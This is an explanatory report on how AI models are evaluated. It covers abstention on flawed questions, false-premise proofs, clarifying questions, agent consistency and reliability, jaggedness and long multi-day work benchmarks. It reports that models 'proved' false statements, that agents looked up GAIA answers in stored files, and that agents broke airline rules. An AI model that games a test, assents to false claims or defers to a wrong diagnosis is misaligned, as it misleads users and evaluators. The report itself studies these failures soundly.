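The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. A model got credit for saying it didn't know, asking for clarification or pointing out the flaw. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of the Llama model were hardly better than smaller ones.

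Kirichenko and colleagues also took problems from GPQA Diamond and other exams and deleted everything but the final question. They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average across the benchmark, and they also did worse on the mathematics and science questions. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often, and on one set less often.

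A likely reason is that this training rewards correct final answers, and every problem it uses has one. Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model from each stage of training, and abstention also got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. However, the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models from early 2025, and changing the amount of reasoning OpenAI's o1 did had mixed effects.

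Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o pointed out the missing number 47% of the time, in answers about as long as its answers to the complete problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so only 16.5% of the time, and its answers were more than twice as long as usual. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. But o1, also a reasoning model, pointed out the missing number most often, 56% of the time, so training a model to reason does not always make it worse at this.

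The reasoning models often noticed early that something was missing, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. So part of the problem is that they don't act on what they notice, much like the models that answered despite low confidence.

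School can have a similar effect on people. In a French experiment from around 1980, children heard how many sheep and goats were on a ship and had to say how old the captain was. Many added the numbers.

Models still show large gaps in more recent tests. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses 274 problems with missing or conflicting information and sorts some of the flaws into six types. No model was strong on all six. Several did fairly well when a number was missing, but models had more trouble when a condition or qualifier was too vague.

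These flaws are all artificial, but Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *Soohak*. They paid mathematicians and students to write new problems, and kept 99 that reviewers had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or having no unique answer. A model got credit only if it identified the flaw. The best of 11 models, GLM-5, did so 49% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.

GLM-5 scored only 10% on 340 hard problems without such flaws, compared with 30% for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-235B scored nearly as well as GLM-5, at 8%, but identified only 3% of the flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the hard problems but did not clearly improve them on the flawed ones. No human team attempted the flawed problems, so we don't know how experts would have scored. The people who submitted them had presumably overlooked the flaws.

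### False premises

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 problems from mathematics competitions into false statements and asked ten models to prove them. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%.

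Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.62). DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the third-highest score on the originals, was an exception. GPT-5 also did worse on problems it found harder. On those that required a proof, it accepted 48% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original and 22% when it had succeeded. So a lack of mathematical ability explains some of the errors but not all.

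One could object that a request to prove something implies that it is true, and that a student in an exam would assume so too. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the problem first, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. The model mostly improved by proving the correct theorem without mentioning that the user's version was false. This is better than a bogus proof, but a user who doesn't read closely may still believe the false version.

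MathArena has since made the test harder by altering statements from research papers that appeared between February and April 2026. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. The table compares results on 87 such statements with accuracy on ordinary questions from research papers, as *Beyond Benchmarks* gives them:

| Model | Ordinary research questions | False statements |
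|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost equally on ordinary questions, but GPT-5.4 passes more than twice as often on false statements, a gap that could not be guessed from the ordinary scores alone. The two abilities are still related, since the models rank in the same order in both columns of the table. GPT-5.5's large improvement over GPT-5.4 shows that the weakness is not permanent, and newer models may do better again.

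Models can be good at noticing missing information and still accept invented information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem in which a man called Jones sells 14 items at an unstated price. When the question included the fact that he was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question introduced a price of $3 per item with "given that", the model answered $42. This is a weak example of an error, because a user may well be supplying a new fact. The error is clearer in questions about a written passage, where models sometimes falsely claimed that the passage contained the invented figure.

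Multiple-choice questions with no correct option cause similar trouble, as the altered medical exams showed. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each question about Arctic science twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it, and lets the model abstain both times. This design is useful because it distinguishes a model that detects the missing answer, and so abstains only when there is no right option, from one that is just cautious and abstains on both versions.

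### Asking for what is missing

An expert who notices that information is missing must then work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (2025) gives models problems that each lack one fact and has them choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 91% of school mathematics problems, but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. The models tested are now old. Because they were told to choose a question, the results also don't show whether they would have asked one unprompted.

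Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can do more damage by not asking because they may work for hours on a wrong guess. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from the instructions for long tasks and lets agents question a simulated user who can see the original instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) sums up this and related work, reporting that vague instructions make agents do worse, that asking recovers part of the loss, and that models differ widely in how they ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates vagueness about the goal, the context and the constraints so researchers can see which an agent handles badly.

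Asking more questions is not always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software, points out that a question must be relevant to the task and answerable by the user. Someone who reports that a program crashes may know what she clicked but not which line of code is at fault. Tests with simulated users avoid much of this difficulty. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated user always supplies the missing fact, while real users may be unsure, give partial information or refuse to answer.

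A 2025 trial shows how much this matters. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

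Bean and colleagues didn't measure how much of this gap of at least 60 points comes from information that the models never asked for, but they give some clues. In 16 of 30 conversations they examined, the participant's first message left out part of the description. The participants had the whole description in front of them, so they could have supplied the rest if a model had asked. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of all conversations, so about 25 points of the gap arose because the model didn't name one, due to missing information or misunderstanding. The other 35 or so arose because participants left a relevant condition that the model had mentioned out of their answers. Better questions from the models might have reduced this loss too, by letting them rule out other conditions and be more definite.

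The models scored 94.9% when someone else had already selected the relevant facts, as on an exam. The trial used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but we could not determine that from their scores on complete descriptions.

### Choosing a research problem

Researchers have to decide which questions are worth years of work, and there is no answer key for that. One way to test models on this is to compare their research ideas with those of experts. In an initial study by Si and colleagues, language-technology researchers rated ideas without knowing who had written them and judged the model's to be more novel than the experts'. The model had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and the system then removed duplicates and ranked the rest, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

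In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested whether research ideas that sound good hold up when carried out. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. On a ten-point scale, the overall score of the model's ideas fell by 1.98 points between the proposal and the finished project, compared with 0.63 for the experts' ideas. Novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for the model's ideas and 0.01 for the experts'.

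The change was clearest for effectiveness, meaning how well the proposed method works. Reviewers had expected the model's ideas to work better than the experts' (6.00 against 4.83), but after the experiments the score for the model's ideas fell to 4.13, while the score for the experts' ideas barely changed, at 4.78. That final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study is better evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas than that those ideas were worse than the experts'.

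Expert reviewers were also poor judges of the model's ideas until someone had tried them. Choosing a promising problem is hard for people too, and a model trained on experts' ratings of proposals might learn to write ideas that merely sound promising. The study covers only part of choosing a problem, because Si and colleagues had already picked the topics. It also used a model from 2024.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of models' ideas with the range found in published papers. A model could produce good ideas but keep returning to the same few topics, and rating each idea separately would not reveal this.

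## How steady is a model's performance across attempts and wordings?

A candidate answers each exam question once, so her score doesn't show whether she would give the same answers next week, or if the questions were worded differently. This is easy to check with a model. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, but in several cases it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, Cicek said in a news release quoted by HealthDay (2026). Someone who asked only once would not have seen this inconsistency.

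### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate. The first fails at random, with a 90% chance of success on every task and every attempt. The second always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Researchers use three measures to tell such systems apart:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.
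- **Outcome consistency** is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed.

The first system has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The second system's probability of success, *p*, is 1 on most tasks and 0 on the others, so its outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², is 1 on every task.

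| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

An airline that lets a system issue refunds without supervision should prefer the second system, because staff can learn which requests the system gets wrong and handle those themselves. A mathematician with a proof checker should prefer the first, because she can run it eight times and keep any proof that passes. The second would fail on the same tenth of her problems however often she ran it.

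Outcome consistency has to be read together with accuracy, since a system that fails every task every time also scores 1. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, completed only 20.5% of a set of customer service tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80 on the same tasks. The two models were about equally consistent, but Claude 3 Haiku's consistency came mostly from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

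### The Princeton study

Those results come from a larger project at Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete tasks from two benchmarks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files and each have a single correct answer. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

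Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also ran the tasks with paraphrased instructions, with tools that failed a fifth of the time, and with changes to the format of the data. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take the actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
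| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes of data format, and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well except for causing a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a high average.

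Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly a matter of scale. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent completed 17% of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69. The most reliable agent completed 75% and scored 0.87. Reliability scores had little room to rise because even the least accurate agent scored 0.69. The more reliable agent's gap to a perfect reliability score was 58% smaller than the other's, and its error rate was 70% lower, so the improvements in reliability and accuracy were closer than the raw scores suggest. The six most reliable agents were also the six most accurate.

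### Attempts at the same task

Consistency was one of the dimensions that improved least. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one.

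OpenAI's models show that accuracy can rise with little change in consistency. In one of the two settings the team tested, GPT-5.2 answered 33% of the GAIA questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.58. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 63% but an outcome consistency of only 0.60.

A task scores 0.36 for outcome consistency when an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, or on one of five, and 0.04 when the attempts split three to two. To average 0.60, GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Its failures were not purely random, because a 63% chance of success on every question would have given an outcome consistency of about 0.25 over five attempts. It resembles a mixture of the two imaginary systems, with some questions it always gets right, some it never does, and many in between.

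The least accurate agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA answered 13% of the questions correctly. But its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest with three agents that answered between 69% and 79% correctly. Agents with middling accuracy have the most room to be inconsistent, so a model may become less consistent as it improves from very poor to fairly good.

The settings may also have made newer models look less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. Most of the remaining variation comes from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. But users can't change the temperature on reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, and some of their inconsistency could come from the extra randomness of those settings.

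These figures are from the final version of the study. An early preprint used a formula that gave a consistency score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Several readers noticed the mistake. While preparing the final version, the team also found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA questions in a file stored with each task and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They removed the answers from the files and blocked the common sites.

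### Confidence and rule-breaking

Calibration and safety improved the most. After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Older models were often confident about tasks they had failed, while recent models' ratings, especially those of Claude models, were closer to their success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination, or how well a model's ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57, barely better than chance. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were almost useless for deciding which results to trust.

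Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken a rule and how seriously, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its judgments may be unreliable.

### Paraphrased questions

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in a different order. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded in ways meant to preserve their meaning. One agent on GAIA normally answered 68.5% of questions correctly. It kept 99% of that accuracy when tools failed but only 77% when the questions were paraphrased, which brings its accuracy down to about 53%.

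This is surprising, because these models are best at language. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much freedom the task allows. If a customer rephrases a request to cancel a flight, the agent still has only a few sensible actions. On GAIA, different wording may lead an agent to run a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

Some of the drop may be due to the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote. If a paraphrase left out a detail, the original answer might no longer be correct. The metric also counts any improvement under paraphrasing as no change, so random variation between runs can only lower the score. But both problems apply to all the agents, and some scores barely dropped, so the paraphrases can't all have been faulty.

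Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 1,171 multiple-choice questions from 30 sample exams for software testers. Because the exams are public, they checked for memorisation by altering 515 of the questions, substituting synonyms and reordering the options. They gave the altered questions to only two of the best models, so these results can't show whether models with higher exam scores are less sensitive to wording. The medical exams that Wen and colleagues altered are more informative on that point, since shuffling the options affected small models much more than large ones.

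Whether a model passes the software-testing exams can also depend on its version. Only two models reached the 65% pass mark on all 30 exams, and one was a version of GPT-5 dated August 2025. The current version of GPT-5 failed one exam, on software for the gambling industry, with an average of 64.2% over three runs. The August version scored 67.5% on it. The exam has 40 questions, so the two scores differ by a little over one question.

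On an exam about generative AI, the same two versions scored 95% and 72%. Ul Haq and Cabot describe the differences between the versions as minor, so a problem in the testing may be more likely to explain the gap than a difference in knowledge. Either way, someone who read only one of these scores could badly misjudge the other version. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

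### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

A perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always claimed to be certain. One could therefore argue that developers should just make models more accurate and reliability will follow. The mathematics partly supports this argument, because a system with accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.64 at 90% accuracy, the score of the imaginary system that fails at random, to 0.96 at 99%.

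Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument works at the limit but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Below the limit, two models with similar accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their data, for example, one agent on GAIA had an accuracy of 55% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while GPT-5.5 was more accurate, at 63%, but less consistent, at 0.60.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make about 100 errors a day at 99% accuracy, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach this range. They acknowledge that reliability would be perfect in about three years if it kept rising at the same rate, but they expect progress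 to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The threshold is lower when someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion loses a little time to a bad one, and coding assistants became popular while they were still quite unreliable. Pan and colleagues would also count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the task to a person. By that standard, a model could become more reliable without solving any more tasks if it could tell which ones it was failing, but this ability, called discrimination, has improved least on GAIA.

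The study's two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other scaffolds might give different results. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and higher scores aren't always better, since a writer who asks for story ideas doesn't want the same ones every time.

The study didn't test people five times on the same tasks, so it can't show that models are less consistent than people. Human experts also contradict themselves, as Goldberg's clinicians did when they judged personality tests. An airline's staff might well give different refunds to customers with identical complaints.

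### Jaggedness

A model can also do well on some tasks and fail on others that people find no harder, which researchers call jaggedness. The word became popular after Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with more than 700 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who could use it completed about 12% more of them and worked about 25% faster than those who couldn't. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, consultants with access to it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants could not easily tell when to rely on the model.

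A year later, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that several families of models still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy. The models did worse on harder questions, as people do, but users could not simply trust them at any level of difficulty. Newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a wrong answer. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

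The software-testing exams offer a more recent comparison. They sort questions into levels, from recalling a term to analysing a situation. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, correctly answered 98% of the questions on recall, 89% on understanding, 86% on applying a concept, and 81% on analysis. So it generally did worse on the levels the examiners consider harder. But none of the 60 models answered every question correctly at any level, and even Gemini 3 Flash missed two of the 114 recall questions. Unless the answer key is wrong on those two, this looks like a milder version of what Zhou and colleagues found.

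The subjects of the exams reveal larger differences:

| Exam | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based testing | 91.2% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Test analyst (older syllabus) | 46.9% | 83.5% | 75.6% |
| Game testing | 70.0% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Gambling industry testing | 57.5% | 64.2% | 60.0% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst of the 30 scores shrank from 44 points to 34. Most of the narrowing came from the test analyst exam, GPT-4o's weakest. Scores on game and gambling software hardly changed, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on all four of these exams, perhaps because its settings allowed less reasoning. Scores have therefore become somewhat more even across exams, but newer models have not reliably improved where older ones were weak.

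These differences count as jaggedness only if people find the gambling exam no harder than the others, and Ul Haq and Cabot give no results for human candidates. The Spanish medical exams do have human results, and they show that the models' advantage over people was unusually large on some questions that most candidates got wrong. So in early 2026 the models' strengths still differed from people's. To measure whether that difference is shrinking, researchers would need to give the same questions to several generations of models, including enough hard ones that the newest models don't get nearly everything right.

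## Does exam success carry over to work that takes days?

An exam question takes minutes, while an audit or a research project can take days or weeks. A longer project gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 50 right only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Long projects may also require abilities that exams don't test, such as deciding what the steps should be, in which case exam accuracy alone isn't enough to predict success on them.

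### Linked questions about one patient

In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) measured how errors add up over a few related questions. They took 189 cases from China's medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case describes a patient and has two to four questions, for instance about the diagnosis and then the treatment. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly.

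| Model | Questions right | Cases passed | Cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

All four models passed about as many cases as their accuracy on single questions would predict, so the stricter scoring of cases explains most of the drop from questions to cases. But Cha and colleagues put each question to the model in a new conversation, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't mislead the model when it chose a treatment, and the model couldn't reconsider the diagnosis. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether a model could manage a patient from start to finish.

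### Open-ended questions in law and finance

Professionals also get questions that have no single right answer. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write 1,100 questions of the kind they or their clients would ask, and discouraged exam-like ones. For each question, the writer listed 10 to 30 criteria for grading an answer and gave each a weight, such as plus 10 for a crucial point or minus 10 for a harmful error. A model then graded the answers. In a check on 101 questions, the better models considered for grading agreed with experts about as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

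The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, out of 1. On the hardest questions they were 0.39 and 0.37, but Akyürek and colleagues had defined "hardest" by how badly the tested models did, so low scores were partly guaranteed. They also report no human scores, and a busy lawyer might miss many of the criteria too. The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. Models made inaccurate judgments and sometimes reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Such an answer would get full marks on a multiple-choice exam, but a client who has to defend the conclusion in court needs the reasoning as well.

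### One piece of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their own jobs. The tasks would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human's, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

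That is close to parity, and models have improved since. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by over 100 Elo points on a related benchmark, GDPval-AA v2. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of them. The lead doesn't measure how often either model would beat a person.

GDPval's tasks resemble exam questions in that someone has already worked out what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. They gave the full context in the request, and GPT-5 did worse when they removed some of it.

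Real requests are often much shorter than those in GDPval, which Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) found to average 337 words. The requests they wrote for *DAYJOB* average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance. Each comes with about 20 files or more, some irrelevant or out of date. Professionals would need an estimated 14 to 17 hours per task on average. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, while the median configuration passed 0.6% and 2.5%.

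These scores are low partly because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has around 50. An agent that met each of 50 criteria 97.2% of the time, independently, would pass just 24% of tasks. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 62% of attempts in healthcare and 58% in finance. They give no pass rate for people, so professionals might also do badly if they had to meet every criterion. The grader was another Claude model, which might favour work by Claude models.

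Some failures, however, are too serious to blame on a strict rule. In one task, a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send a new client's first fund reports that day. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended delaying the reports, but it missed this one and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

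In another task, a clinician wants to discharge a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient's notes mention neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a vascular cause in its reasoning, concluded "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary," and supported the discharge. A Grok model given the same notes recommended holding the discharge for emergency tests. An exam writer testing knowledge of torn arteries would have asked for the most likely cause of the symptoms, which would have removed the hardest part of the task, noticing that the diagnosis might be wrong.

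### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

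The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Agents did badly here even though Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied almost half the comparisons on GDPval in the same month. The projects here take longer, but they also involve much more design, video and 3D modelling and much less writing, so length may not explain the whole difference.

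Success rates on these projects have since risen very quickly:

| Date | Best model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Not all of the increase is due to better models, because by July the testers were giving agents up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise drafts. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the index leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that run for months. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in just over a year is strong evidence that the early scores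 were not a lasting limit. The top score in November was not typical of leading models, since the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 21.3%.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of professions. Experts in 55 subfields submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks require specialist software, and programs check most of the results against the expert's own. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest, but Sun and colleagues had put tasks in the hardest group because most agents failed them.

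The same configuration scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of shorter tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, but only 23.3% on the Berkeley tasks that also run on Linux. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of another configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that didn't know a profession's methods tended to write makeshift programs instead of using its usual software. If most failures happen when the agent decides what to do, making it carry out each step more carefully will help only a little.

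Newer models do much better on this benchmark too. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4%. The rise from 24.0% is only a rough guide to progress, because the revised version has 122 public tasks and the original study had 152.

Epoch AI judged models by the standard it applies to its own staff, using tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch is one small organisation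 and its tasks aren't a representative sample of office work, but the people who set the standard do this work themselves.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but they think a perfect score would not mean that a model could do a whole job. The benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, while a job also includes working out which tasks to do.

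### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a single number to describe how a model copes with tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person.
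2. It has the model attempt each task several times and records the share of attempts that succeed.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The point where it crosses 80% gives the 80% horizon.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, which is two working days. The model may finish the same task in minutes.

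Horizons have grown fast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. GPT-4's successors have progressed from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take more than a working day, so high scores on short questions have not meant that a model can do only short tasks.

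In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding where a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that point, and there are too few long tasks to do this for a strong model. METR published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider it robust.

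### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive substance decays. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

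0.5^(*t*/*H*)

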